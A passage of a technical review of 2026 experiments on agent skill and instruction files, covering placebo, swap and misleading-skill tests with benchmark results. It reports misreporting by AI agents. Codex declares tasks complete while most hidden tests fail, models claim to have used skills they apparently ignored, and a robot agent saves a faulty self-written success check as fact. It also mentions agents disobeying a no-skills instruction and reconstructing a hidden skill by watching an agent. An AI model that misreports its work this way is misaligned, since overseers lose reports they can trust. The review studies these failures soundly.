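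Khatri then examined four failures in which the agent missed only a few tests, and judged that the agents lacked programming skill, not facts about the project. In one, the agent knew the rule it had to enforce but connected the check wrongly. He reran two such tasks with both agents, and the instruction file never turned a consistent failure into a pass. On one task, Claude Code passed two of three runs without the text, one with the full text and none with the reference pages. Two tasks can't establish much, but they illustrate how an accurate, relevant file can still lack what the agent needs.

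Khatri's study also includes a real case similar to the test-suite rule in the online shop example. The instruction file for opshin, a compiler, includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run without the text, 2.44 times with it and 1.67 times with the reference pages, which for opshin had the same content. Its average running time fell from 2,689 seconds without the text to 2,066 and 2,032 seconds respectively, while its success rate didn't measurably change. Khatri found this pattern only after the fact, in a set of four tasks, one of which showed a slight difference in the opposite direction (*p* = 0.25). Gloaguen and colleagues found that their agents tested more with instruction files, so if Khatri's pattern is real, an instruction file can make an agent do more work or less, depending on its instructions.

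### A few cases account for most of the benefit

Nearly half of the total gain from skills on SkillsBench comes from the ten tasks that improved most, which make up 11% of the benchmark. Those tasks improved by 67 points on average, and without them the average gain would be about 10 points. In the most extreme case, a task that involves simulating how a language model's server reuses stored computations, agents passed 1 of 54 runs without skills and 51 of 54 with them.

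In *Skill or Skip?*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) counted gains and losses directly by running agents on the same cases with skills enabled and disabled, for 513 pairs of runs. The cases came from AlfWorld (the household text game from the ReAct studies), a benchmark of multi-step function calls and another of customer service conversations. The models were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Some skills were ready-made sequences of actions that the agent could run, so disabling them removed more than text.

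Enabling skills improved the outcome in 13.5% of the pairs (about 69), worsened it in 8.4% (about 43) and had no clear effect in 78.2% (about 401). About 112 outcomes changed, but the net gain was only about 26, or 5 percentage points. Some of those changes are probably noise, but noise alone should produce about as many gains as losses. If the pairs were independent, a split as uneven as 69 to 43 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

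Chen and colleagues compared the wording of each task with the name and description of the skill the agent used. The two matched almost as closely in the harmful cases as in the helpful ones. A person choosing a skill to install therefore can't tell whether it will help from how well its description fits the task.

The same skills can also help one model and hurt another. In AlfWorld, they raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's success rate from 66.4% to 69.5% and lowered the 8-billion-parameter version's from 78.9% to 75.8%. The larger model called 2.55 skills per game, and 29% of its calls failed to run properly. Chen and colleagues then trained it on pairs of continuations, one calling a skill and the other skipping it. After three rounds, it called 0.44 skills per game and succeeded in 86.7% of games. The training also rewarded successful play in general, so better choices about skills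 may not explain all the improvement.

### Deleting, withholding and forbidding

These studies differ in what they remove. Li and colleagues leave out the whole skill folder, Wang and colleagues withhold only a skill's body, and Gloaguen and colleagues delete the instruction file. Researchers could also leave the skill installed and tell the agent not to use it.

*Agent Skills Matter* (Geng, He and colleagues, 2026) studies whether an outsider can reconstruct a company's hidden skill by watching its agent. An outsider can't delete files on the company's server, so the researchers leave the skill installed and put an instruction such as "Do not use any skills" before the task. They call this condition "skill-disabled", a label that could also describe an arm with no skill installed.

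| Method | What the agent loses | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the skill or instruction file | All of its text | Other documentation, and possibly a copy in the version history |
| Withhold a skill's body | The procedure | The name and description |
| Forbid the use of skills | The procedure, if the agent obeys | The name and description, plus a new instruction |

Deleting the file most directly tests whether to have it at all, provided no copies remain that the agent can read. An agent that can run commands may find earlier copies in the project's version history. On CtxBench, Gloaguen and colleagues also deleted the commit history.

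Withholding only the body of a skill file shows what its instructions add for an agent that already has the skill's name and description. This test can miss the effect of a rule such as "use `make migration`" if the description already names the command.

Forbidding an agent to use a skill takes away the skill's procedure and also adds an order to the prompt. The order might make the agent more cautious, and if it covers all skills, it also blocks others the agent would have used. The agent might also disobey, so an experimenter has to check the log for loaded skills before treating the run as one without them.

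### What removal cannot separate

Deleting a file removes its content, but it also shortens the agent's context and may lead the agent to do less work. If the agent then solves fewer tasks, researchers can't tell which of these changes caused the drop by comparing only runs with and without the file.

Li and colleagues note that their gains "could partly reflect 'more context'" instead of the procedures themselves. Their data give some reason to doubt that length alone is the cause, because the longest skills would then be expected to help most. Tasks with compact skills gained 19.0 points and those with standard-length skills gained 21.5, while those with the longest, most comprehensive documentation gained only 0.7. But the short and long skills belonged to different tasks, so differences between the tasks could explain the pattern.

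Extra computation is harder to rule out, because instructions often work by making the agent do more. If a file leads an agent to run more tests and the agent then catches a bug, a general request to test thoroughly might have had the same effect. Liu and colleagues' work on improving the skills that agents find shows how hard it can be to separate the effect of a skill's content from that of extra computation. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that comes without skills, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 57.7% without skills, 61.4% with skills it had found, and 65.5% after adapting those skills to the task. To adapt them, it read the task, attempted a solution and judged the result. The agent with adapted skills therefore had both better-fitting text and an extra attempt to learn from, while the agent without skills had neither. Giving the agent without skills a practice attempt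 would show how much the practice contributed.

To separate these causes, an experimenter has to keep a file in place and change one property of it. *SkillJuror* (2026) compares variants of the same skill that are organized differently but have the same task scope, available helpers, required steps and form of output. To control for the amount of text, an experimenter can use a placebo file.

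## Does an irrelevant file of the same length do as well?

An irrelevant file often does about as well as a real one when the agent can already do the task, mainly because neither helps. In experiments from 2026, irrelevant text almost never raised scores and sometimes lowered them by a few points. Irrelevant text was useless on tasks that depended on information found only in the real file.

### Splitting an effect into length and content

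The design needs three arms that all attempt the same tasks. If C0 is the success rate with no file, C1 the rate with the real file and C2 the rate with a placebo file, then:

- total effect = C1 − C0
- length effect = C2 − C0
- content effect = C1 − C2

The effects of a file's length and content always add up to its total effect. Suppose an agent solves 50% of its tasks with no file, 54% with the online shop's change-schema file and 47% with an equally long file about resizing images. The real file adds 4 points overall. The result with the irrelevant file suggests that length alone lowers the score by 3 points, so the content raises it by 7. A developer who knew this might try to shorten the file while keeping its rules.

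C2 appears in both differences with opposite signs, so an error in it shifts them in opposite directions. If the placebo arm scores 2 points too low by chance, the length effect looks 2 points worse and the content effect 2 points better. A harmful length effect alongside a helpful content effect may therefore partly reflect a placebo score that was low by chance.

The name "length effect" is also a simplification. A placebo file contains instructions, and trying to follow them may make an agent do worse, even if they are short. In one arm, Zhao and colleagues used strings of meaningless characters, which contain no instructions but could still distract a model.

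### Web development skills

Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, applied this design to Web-Bench, a benchmark of 50 web projects. Each project has 20 tasks in a fixed order. The model gets two attempts at each task, and the run ends if both fail. Yang and Fan matched 31 published skills to the projects whose main technology they cover, which gave 117 pairs of skill and project. The placebo was another of the 31 skills, irrelevant to the project and within 5% of the real skill's size. They put only the SKILL.md text into the prompt and left any extra files in the agent's workspace to match the lengths. Each model ran three times per pair in each arm.

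The table gives changes in the pass rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Total effect | Length effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

On average, all four models did worse with a relevant skill than with none, while using at least 72% more tokens. Sonnet lost 4.2 points with the real skill and 3.3 with the placebo, so most of its loss didn't depend on the skill's content. Qwen also did significantly worse with the placebo. For GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek the placebo made almost no difference, and Yang and Fan conclude that the content misled these models. If they are right, Sonnet would benefit from a shorter file and GPT-5.1 from better content.

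This split is less certain than it looks in the table. One early failure forfeits all the later tasks in a project, so scores can swing widely. Sonnet's average varied by 4.4 points across the three repeats without a skill and by 3.6 points with one, which is about the size of its whole loss. The content effects for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek are little more than a point, and Yang and Fan don't claim statistical significance for them. Sonnet's content effect is nearly the same as GPT-5.1's. The evidence that length hurts Sonnet and Qwen is stronger than the evidence that content hurts GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek.

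The skill's content affected individual runs even with Sonnet. One task asked for a "Create Blog" window. With and without the skill, Sonnet's first attempt failed because the heading and the button had the same text, and the automated test couldn't tell them apart. On its second attempt without the skill, Sonnet renamed the button "Submit" and passed. With the skill, which said button labels should name the action, Sonnet chose "Create Blog Post". That label still contained the heading's words, so the test failed again and the run ended at task 4. This happened in one of the three repeats.

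In another project, a widget that reloads a page when the user pulls it down, Sonnet passed no tasks without a skill, none with the placebo and 18% with the relevant skill. The length effect is therefore zero and the content effect is 18 points. The first test had rejected an empty element as invisible, and the skill included advice to give such elements both text and an explicit visibility setting.

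The real skill beat no skill in only 17% to 36% of the combinations, depending on the model, and in most of those cases it also beat the placebo. But Yang and Fan selected the combinations by their high scores with the real skill, which weakens the comparison with the placebo because the real skill would win some of them by luck alone.

A skill's effect in one model also barely predicted its effect in another, with correlations between models ranging from −0.08 to +0.12. Yang and Fan infer that a skill's value depends on the model that uses it. That may well be true, but correlations would also be near zero if chance accounted for most of the measured effect for each combination of skill and model.

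They also removed parts of the skills in five combinations where the skill had helped on average. Without the example code, DeepSeek's pass rate fell by 8.3 points and Sonnet's rose by 15.3. The removal also cut about 34,000 input tokens per run, so Sonnet may have benefited from losing the examples themselves or just from a shorter prompt. Replacing the examples with irrelevant code of the same length would help to separate these two explanations.

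### Data-science skills

Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, tested skills written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, one for each of four kinds of work: cleaning data, writing database queries, running statistical tests and producing structured reports. Nine model configurations each attempted 56 tasks, answering in a single response without tools. Huang ran every task three times and took the majority result, for 504 outcomes per arm.

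The placebo was a skill about setting up office supplies, with the same layout as the real skill and within 1% of its length. Huang used coherent instructions because random strings might distract a model in an unrealistic way, and describes the file as a control rather than a harmless placebo.

The pass rate was 68.3% with no skill, 67.5% with the full skill and 66.9% with the office-supply skill. The last two columns count outcomes that differed between the two arms.

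| Effect | Difference in points | 95% interval | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total (real skill − no skill) | −0.8 | −3.8 to +2.0 | 19 | 23 |
| Length (placebo − no skill) | −1.4 | −3.4 to +0.6 | 14 | 21 |
| Content (real skill − placebo) | +0.6 | −2.2 to +3.4 | 26 | 23 |

The real skill beat the office-supply skill by three outcomes out of 504. All three intervals include zero, but they are also consistent with true effects of two or three points. A version of the skill cut to its core procedure, about a third of the original length, also scored 67.5%, which further suggests that length mattered little here.

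The tasks left little room for improvement. Without a skill, the models passed more than 80% of the time on 28 of the 56 tasks and less than 30% of the time on another 11. Huang also didn't test a skill written by a human expert, so it's unclear whether a good one would have raised the pass rates on these tasks.

The skill seemed to do harm only in data cleaning, where the pass rate fell from 57.1% to 50.8%. Huang attributes the drop to conflicts between the skill's general rules and specific instructions in the tasks. One task required filling in missing ages with the median, but the skill's reference notes recommended copying the previous value. The model followed the notes and failed.

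The placebo results suggest that such conflicts are only part of the explanation. Instructions about office supplies are unlikely to contradict a task about missing ages, yet with the office-supply skill, the pass rate in data cleaning fell to 52.4%. This was a net loss of six out of 126 outcomes, compared with eight for the real skill. On average, the real skill's content can account for only the difference of two outcomes, which could easily be chance.

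### When only the file has the answer

In *SkillCenter*, Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 216,938 skills and tested when adding them to a prompt helps. Their four models also worked without tools, in a single pass. In the first experiment, three of the models attempted 503 tasks sampled from about 2,000 in programming and data processing. In one arm, a keyword search picked three skills from the collection for each task. In the placebo arm, every task came with the same three irrelevant skills, matched in length. The figures in parentheses are net tasks gained or lost compared with no skill.

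| Model | Tasks counted | No skill | Three retrieved skills | Three irrelevant skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 454 | 96% | 96% (+1) | 96% (+1) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,979 | 87% | 83% (−77) | 84% (−57) |
| GPT-5 mini | 499 | 93% | 91% (−9) | 91% (−7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 500 | 93% | 92% (−4) | 93% (0) |

The retrieved skills never beat the irrelevant ones. Only Haiku did significantly worse with retrieved skills than with none (*p* < 0.001). The drop was 3.9 points, with 2.9 attributed to length and 1.0 to content.

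Sha and colleagues think the retrieved skills were redundant because the models could already do these tasks. But many of those skills may have been irrelevant. The search used only titles, and in a later experiment it returned items such as a TensorFlow recipe when the task needed a research protocol that was in the collection. To the extent that this also happened in the first experiment, it compared one set of irrelevant skills with another. Sha and colleagues also excluded every subject area in which a model solved nothing without skills, where a good skill could have helped most.

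Better search might not solve the problem either. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) compares five marketplace skills for each of 23 tasks, and the skills ranked as more relevant didn't necessarily help more.

For their second experiment, Sha and colleagues wrote 260 small tasks, each governed by an arbitrary convention. One kind of task used a custom checksum, a short code computed from data to reveal errors. The method for computing it appeared only in an accompanying skill, so a model could not work it out from the task. The third experiment used 18 real research skills from the collection. Each task asked for details recorded in one of those skills, such as the dose of a reagent or the size of a study group.

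In both experiments, every model scored 0% with no skill, 0% with the placebo and 0% with the skills that the keyword search returned. These are the results when the researchers supplied the one skill that the task needed:

| Model | Invented conventions | Details from research skills |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72% | 72% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 61% |

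Each model was tested on 43 to 210 invented-convention tasks, enough to be sure of differences this large. The file's length has no effect, and its content accounts for the entire gain. The earlier results with "foo" and "bar" as labels also support this.

The researchers built these tasks so that only the file could supply the answer, and the third experiment mostly required a model to find values in a text it had been given. The results therefore show that models read a skill and can apply it, but not how often real work depends on such a skill. In the shop's file, the rule about the full test suite is the only one that comes close to telling a model something it couldn't find elsewhere.

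### A harmful rule

A placebo can also show that a file's content does harm. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (November 2026), Dhuri tested four coding agents on small web applications, each with three successive tasks and a set of hidden tests. The three arms were no instruction file, a 278-word file of rules about security, payments and data handling, and a neutral 280-word file with no checkable rules. The table gives the share of hidden tests passed after the last task.

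| Agent | Applications per arm | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 20 | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 12 | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 11 to 13 | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 12 | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Codex lost 31 points with the rules file and gained 1 with the neutral file, so its length effect is +1 point and its content effect is −32 points.

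The cause was a clash between two rules. One requires an idempotency key for any operation that a user's software might retry, such as a payment. (The key is a code that lets a server recognize a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice.) The other is to implement exactly what the task specifies and nothing else. A third instruction is to settle ambiguities by the strictest reading. Codex applied the first rule strictly and made its applications require a key even where the task hadn't mentioned one. The hidden tests never send a key, so they failed. The other three agents followed the task.

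Codex wrote its own tests, which passed. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, it reported the task complete although fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. Dhuri accepts that the file's wording supports Codex's reading. Codex might have ranked above the other agents on a measure of adherence to the idempotency rule, but it scored far below them on the outcome measure.

The size of the loss is weak evidence about rules files in general. Dhuri alone wrote the rules, the applications and the hidden tests, and didn't plan the clash. The main file of each application has between 57 and 123 lines, with 5 to 12 hidden tests at the last step, so one disputed reading can make most of them fail. Each agent ran once per application and arm, and later tasks inherited mistakes from earlier ones. Codex's loss comes from 6 of its 12 applications. The agents passed nearly every test without a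 file, so the study could detect harm but hardly any benefit. Claude Code's dip to 95.0% with the neutral file may be noise.

### Extra names and descriptions

Song and Wei (2026), in *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, used a different method to study how much extra text hurts performance, and they describe the effect as small. For each task, they started with a library containing only skills that had each raised the pass rate by at least 4 points, then enlarged it to 52, 102 and 202 skills. With 202, the pass rate of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 21 points lower on average.

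They divide this loss into two parts. *Shadowing* is the loss from the agent opening the wrong skills, or none, because other skills are present. *Context overhead* is the loss that remains when the agent makes the same choice but has a longer list in its context.

Suppose an agent with a small library always opens the right skill and passes 60% of its runs. With a large library, it opens the right skill in 70% of runs and passes 55% of those. In the other 30%, it opens a wrong skill and passes only 10%. Its overall pass rate falls to 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 10% = 41.5%, a loss of 18.5 points. Context overhead accounts for 5 of those points, because the pass rate with the right skill open fell from 60% to 55%. The other 13.5 points come from shadowing, in which the agent opens a wrong skill instead of the right one.

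With 202 skills, Song and Wei attribute 14 points to shadowing (95% interval 6 to 26) and 7 points to context overhead (95% interval −13 to 25). Of the two models, Haiku opened no skill in 19% of runs with the small library and 66% with the largest. Sonnet kept opening skills, but it opened at least one unhelpful skill in 14% of its runs with the largest library.

Song and Wei's estimate of the context overhead is indistinguishable from zero, as they say, but its interval reaches 25 points, so it can't establish their other claim, that the overhead is small. The estimate itself, 7 points, is larger than any length effect that Yang and Fan measured. The two studies don't conflict, though, because Song and Wei's data fit a loss of 3 points as well as they fit no loss.

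The true harm may still differ between the two studies, because they added different kinds of text. Song and Wei added names and descriptions. At roughly 100 tokens each, 200 of these come to about 20,000 tokens, more than the longest skill body in Yang and Fan's study. But an agent can ignore an entry in a list of available skills, whereas a skill body in its prompt looks like instructions for the current task, so a shorter skill body could do more damage.

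Song and Wei's method may also miss some of the overhead. They compare runs in which the agent opened only helpful skills. When the agent has 202 skills to choose from, the tasks on which it does this may be easier than the rest. Ordering the agent to open the right skill at every library size would remove this problem.

### Extra computation

An irrelevant file of the same length controls for how much text an agent reads, but not for how much work it then does, so any gain from extra work is counted as an effect of the real file's content.

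Research on learned code libraries shows that a gain in accuracy can be wrongly credited to the library. In these systems, a model saves pieces of its solutions as reusable tools and draws on them later. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two such systems for mathematics that had reported higher accuracy. LEGO-Prover stores lemmas, small proven results that can serve as steps in larger proofs, and TroVE stores Python functions. Both systems hardly ever reused what they had stored. The ablations suggested that the gains came from letting the model correct its errors and from choosing the answer on which several attempts agreed. Both methods take additional computation but don't need a library.

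The same researchers returned to LEGO-Prover in *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025). They found no direct reuse of its lemmas, and evidence against a looser kind of reuse, in which the model adapts a stored lemma without copying it. After they accounted for the computation used, LEGO-Prover did no better than prompting the model directly. The looser kind of reuse is more relevant to skill files, since an agent can use written advice without repeating it.

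More computation doesn't always help. In Huang's study, the median response of the two Claude models without extended reasoning grew from 432 to 783 tokens with the full skill, and both models passed slightly fewer tasks. In Dhuri's study, Codex did far worse with the rules file than with the neutral one, even though it used about 24,000 more tokens per application (roughly 8%).

The possibility that extra computation explains the results matters most where skills raised the pass rate, as they did on SkillsBench. Longer context alone probably didn't produce those gains, because irrelevant text usually had no clear effect or lowered scores in the placebo studies, though none of those studies used SkillsBench tasks. The skills could still have worked partly by making agents do more. An experimenter could test that by letting the agent without skills use as many tokens or attempts as the agent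 with them. No such test is necessary for the conventions Sha and colleagues invented, since a model could reason indefinitely without discovering an arbitrary checksum.

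## What happens when the procedure is reworded, corrupted or swapped?

A placebo test shows whether a file's content matters but not which part of it, so researchers also keep most of the file and change its wording, name or procedure. In tests from 2026, rewording or renaming a useful skill made little difference, while putting a different procedure under the same name removed nearly all of the benefit. Agents given wrong advice often succeeded anyway, but some followed it and failed at tasks they could otherwise do.

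### Seven versions of one skill

Hu and colleagues compared more of these changes than the other studies did. They gave twelve language models 300 logic problems, and gave six of those models another 283 problems from mathematics competitions. The models wrote out their reasoning and then a final answer.

The logic problems use made-up words, so a model can't answer from memory. In one, Alex is a numpus, every numpus is a lorpusoid, every lorpusoid is a shumpusling and every shumpusling is loud. The model has to decide whether "Alex is loud" is true. In this case it is. Some problems need only two such steps and others up to ten.

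The main skill for these problems, Forward Chaining, describes how to apply each rule in its stated direction. "Every numpus is a lorpusoid" lets the model conclude that a numpus is a lorpusoid, but not that a lorpusoid is a numpus. These are the seven conditions:

| Condition | Name the model sees | Procedure the model sees |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| Correct | Forward Chaining | Apply the rules in their stated direction |
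| Paraphrase | Forward Chaining | The same procedure in other words |
| Misleading | Forward Chaining | The same procedure, plus a false rule that permits steps in the reverse direction |
| Name swap | Contradiction Checking | The Forward Chaining procedure |
| Content swap | Forward Chaining | The Contradiction Checking procedure |
| Irrelevant | Problem Formalization | A complete procedure for a different kind of problem |

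Contradiction Checking is also a sound logic skill. The model tries to derive the opposite of a proposed answer from the same facts, and changes the answer if it succeeds. The content swap therefore replaces one sensible logic procedure with another, which is a stricter test than substituting nonsense.

### Counting changed answers

For each problem, Hu and colleagues record reliance (whether the skill changed the answer) and signed utility (whether the change helped or harmed). With true-or-false questions, a changed answer must go either from wrong to right or from right to wrong. If a skill causes *h* helpful changes and *k* harmful ones in *N* problems, the averages are:

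- reliance rate = (*h* + *k*)/*N*
- change in accuracy = (*h* − *k*)/*N*

When GPT-5.4-mini received the correct procedure under the wrong name, 155 of its 300 answers improved and 4 got worse. Its reliance rate, the share of answers that changed, was therefore 53%, and its accuracy rose by 50 points. With the content swap, 54 of GPT-4.1-nano's answers improved and 63 got worse, so its accuracy fell by only 3 points even though 117 answers changed.

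A high reliance rate doesn't show that a model used the procedure. Qwen2.5-7B changed 29% of its answers with the correct skill and 44% with the irrelevant one, and its accuracy was below 50% both times. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is close to guessing, almost any edit to the prompt can change its answer. Comparing the rates for the correct and irrelevant skills is more informative. GPT-5.4-mini changed 56% of its answers with the correct skill and only 10% with the irrelevant one, while GPT-4.1-nano changed 38% and 37%.

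### The name and the procedure

The table shows accuracy on the logic problems without a skill, and the change in percentage points with each version of the skill.

| Model | No skill | Correct | Paraphrase | Misleading | Name swap | Content swap | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29% | +52 | +56 | +50 | +50 | −1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 39% | +49 | +47 | +46 | +43 | +7 | +2 |
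| Qwen2.5-14B | 57% | +17 | +14 | +15 | +16 | +1 | +1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | −1 | −1 | −19 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Eight other models | 47% to 94% | −5 to +3 | −5 to +5 | −1 to +3 | −3 to +4 | −4 to +1 | −10 to +5 |

GPT-5.4-mini keeps nearly all of its 52-point gain when the procedure appears under the wrong name, but loses all of it when another procedure appears under the right name. GPT-5.4-nano and Qwen2.5-14B show the same pattern. Hu and colleagues conclude that a skill's influence comes mostly from its procedure, rather than from its wording or name.

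The evidence for this comes from only three of the twelve models. The other nine gained at most 3 points from the correct skill, so there was no benefit for a swap to preserve or remove. (When asked, most of them still claimed to have used it on nearly every problem.)

Hu and colleagues placed the skill directly in the model's context, so their name swap shows only that the name matters little once the text is there. The name matters more in daily use, when an agent chooses which installed skills to open by their names and descriptions. A wrong name might keep the agent from ever reading the procedure.

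### A score below guessing

Half of the logic statements are true, so guessing would score about 50%, but GPT-5.4-mini scored 29% without a skill. If a fault in the test caused that low score, the 52-point gain might mean little.

Unreadable answers could be one such fault, because they count as wrong. They affected some models, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, where the scoring program could extract an answer from only 78% to 87% of outputs. But it found an answer in every output of both GPT-5.4 models. A habit of answering "false" doesn't explain the score either, since a model that always did so would get half the problems right. GPT-5.4-mini called 123 of the 150 true statements false and 91 of the 150 false statements true, which is far too many errors to come from guessing.

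Traps in the problems could produce this pattern. Each problem has three side chains of rules that lead to the opposite answer, and a model that applies a certain rule backwards ends up on one of them. Hu and colleagues consider the errors consistent with these traps, though the answers alone can't show which path the model took. A model can avoid the traps by following the skill's main instruction, which is to apply rules only forwards. A procedure written for an ordinary task will rarely match the agent's weakness so closely.

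In a further test, Hu and colleagues used 200 easier logic problems with no traps. GPT-5.4-mini and seven other models answered all of them correctly, with and without the skill. The skill therefore helped GPT-5.4-mini only where the model made mistakes without it. The traps may not be the only reason for the difference, because the easier problems also needed fewer steps.

GPT-5.4-mini still gained 50 points with the misleading version, which complicates this explanation because that version permits the backward steps that lead into the traps. The model may have followed the sound instructions and never used the permission. Alternatively, its gain may have come from another part of the procedure, and the direction of the rules may have mattered less than the design of the problems suggests. Deleting the skill's instructions one at a time would help decide between these explanations.

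In mathematics, the six models scored between 77% and 87% without a skill, and no version of the skill changed any of these scores by more than 5 points. The two largest gains, both of 5 points, came from the misleading version and the name swap, so good advice is unlikely to explain them. The skill was Problem Decomposition, a general method for breaking a problem into parts. Models that already solve most competition problems probably do this without being told, just as a coding agent may write a reverse step for a database migration.

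All twelve models are small or fairly old. The six open ones have at most 32 billion parameters, and the other six are the "nano" and "mini" versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. A larger model might avoid the traps without help, as GPT-5-mini did, and then gain nothing from Forward Chaining. The contrast between the two swaps shows that a model can depend on a procedure and ignore its label, but it doesn't measure how often current agents depend on the procedures in their skill files.

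### The same content in a different form

In *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) studied a related question with stronger models and longer tasks. They took 30 tasks from SkillsBench, the benchmark of specialist tasks with human-written skills, and rewrote the skills in four ways. Before rewriting a skill, they made a compact list of its procedures and constraints, and they then checked each new version against that list for omissions and additions.

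For the online shop's change-schema skill, the most abstract version would state principles, such as "every schema change must be reversible". The most concrete would be a checklist: run `make migration`, open the new file, check that it has a reverse step. Xu and Wu also wrote two intermediate versions, one with a procedure and decision points, and a copy of it with one worked example added. Each model attempted every task five times per condition, for 1,800 runs in total. The table shows pass rates.

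| Version of the skills | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| Original | 67.3% | 50.7% |
| Principles | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Procedure | 61.3% | 44.0% |
| Procedure with an example | 62.0% | 45.3% |
| Checklist | 58.7% | 45.3% |

Every version of the skill raised the pass rate by at least 26.7 points for GPT-5.5 and 18.0 for DeepSeek, compared with no skill. The differences between versions were much smaller. The checklist version raised GPT-5.5's pass rate by 0.7 points over the principles version (95% interval −10.0 to +12.0) and lowered DeepSeek's by 6.7 (−14.7 to +0.7). Adding a worked example raised the pass rate by 0.7 points for GPT-5.5 and 1.3 for DeepSeek, and both intervals also include zero.

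Form may still matter despite these results. Xu and Wu estimate that their design could reliably detect only differences of about 8 to 16 points, depending on the comparison. A skill writer would probably care about an effect of 5 points, which this study could easily miss. The versions may also differ in length, so harm from extra text could have canceled out a benefit from concrete steps.

GPT-5.5 did worse with all four rewrites than with the original skills, by 5.3 to 9.3 points. Xu and Wu suggest that the rewrites may have lost useful features such as emphasis, the order of the material or file names. That is plausible, but the interval for each difference includes zero. All four comparisons also use the same runs with the original skills, so every rewrite would look worse if those runs happened to go well.

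Whether a rewording changes the content also depends on the task. "Generate migrations with the project's own tool" could pass as a paraphrase of the shop's first rule, but it leaves out the command. An agent that can find `make migration` in the build file loses little. For the custom checksums that Sha and colleagues invented, an equally loose paraphrase would remove the only source of the answer.

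### Wrong advice

GPT-5-mini solved all 300 logic problems without a skill, but only 81% with the misleading version. That version permitted reasoning backwards, and GPT-5-mini apparently did so and fell into traps it had otherwise avoided. The other versions changed at most 1% of its answers. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-nano scored 94% and 86% without a skill, so their scores could also have dropped a lot, but they changed by 3 points or less.

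The misleading skill contains both the sound procedure and the false rule that contradicts it, so a model can do well by following the procedure and ignoring the rule. In Dhuri's study, three coding agents likewise ignored a conflict between two rules, while Codex applied one of them strictly and lost 31 points. In both cases, the model that failed had scored perfectly or nearly so without the text. A developer who tests a flawed file on one model could easily conclude that the flaw is harmless.

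Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested skills whose central rule was false in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that an agent operates by writing code. GPT-5.5 wrote each of these "toxic" skills along with a useful counterpart that had the same intended scope but a correct rule. Another model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, then attempted 30 randomly chosen tasks in each condition. It succeeded on 23% with no skills, 40% with the useful skills and 20% with the toxic ones.

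If the agent attempted each task once, these rates correspond to about 7, 12 and 6 tasks, so the toxic skills reduced its successes by only one. The researchers had no task-level results from which to estimate the uncertainty. Treating the conditions as independent samples gives a standard error of roughly 12 percentage points for the difference between any two. The useful skills may well have helped, but the test provides almost no evidence about whether the toxic ones did harm. An agent that already fails 77% of its tasks has little room to do worse, and it may also notice from an app's responses that a rule is wrong.

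### Mistakes that agents save

Agents can also write false advice themselves and save it for later tasks. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that learn to control robots. The agent writes a control program, tries it, revises it and saves what worked in a library of code and written notes for the next task.

In one part of the study, the agents had to practice without an outside judge of success. An agent running on Claude Opus 5 wrote its own check for whether the robot had put an object in the right place. It calibrated the check on 16 attempts. Three of these were failures, and in all three the object hadn't moved, so the agent never calibrated the check on an object that moved but landed in the wrong place. The check reported success on 699 later attempts, and 91% of those reports were wrong. The agent stopped trying whenever the check reported success, so 637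 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object.

The agent recorded the check's verdict as a fact, and every later session inherited it. This run scored 4.6% overall, while two others with the same setup but without the faulty check scored 15.5% and 23.6%. Nobody deleted the false note and repeated the run, so this isn't an ablation, and runs with the same setup can differ widely by chance. But the log shows how the mistake led to failures, which the scores alone could not show. Some of the harm came from the check's code rather than the note about it.

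The same happened on real robots. The researchers examined 116 attempts in which an agent's finished program failed or only partly succeeded. In 87 of them, the program fell short because of a restriction or a way of moving that the agent had adopted on its own, usually because of one event in practice. One agent decided the arm could reach no farther than 0.49 meters with the gripper vertical. Tilting the gripper by 15 degrees extends the reach to 0.56 meters, but the agent never retested its rule, and it failed in two scenes where an object lay beyond the limit.

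The study also includes a content swap on a much larger scale. GPT-5.6-sol attempted 105 simulated tasks with no library, with its own library, and with libraries that other models had written:

| Library | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol's own | 42.4% |
| Kimi-k3's | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 5's | 60.6% |

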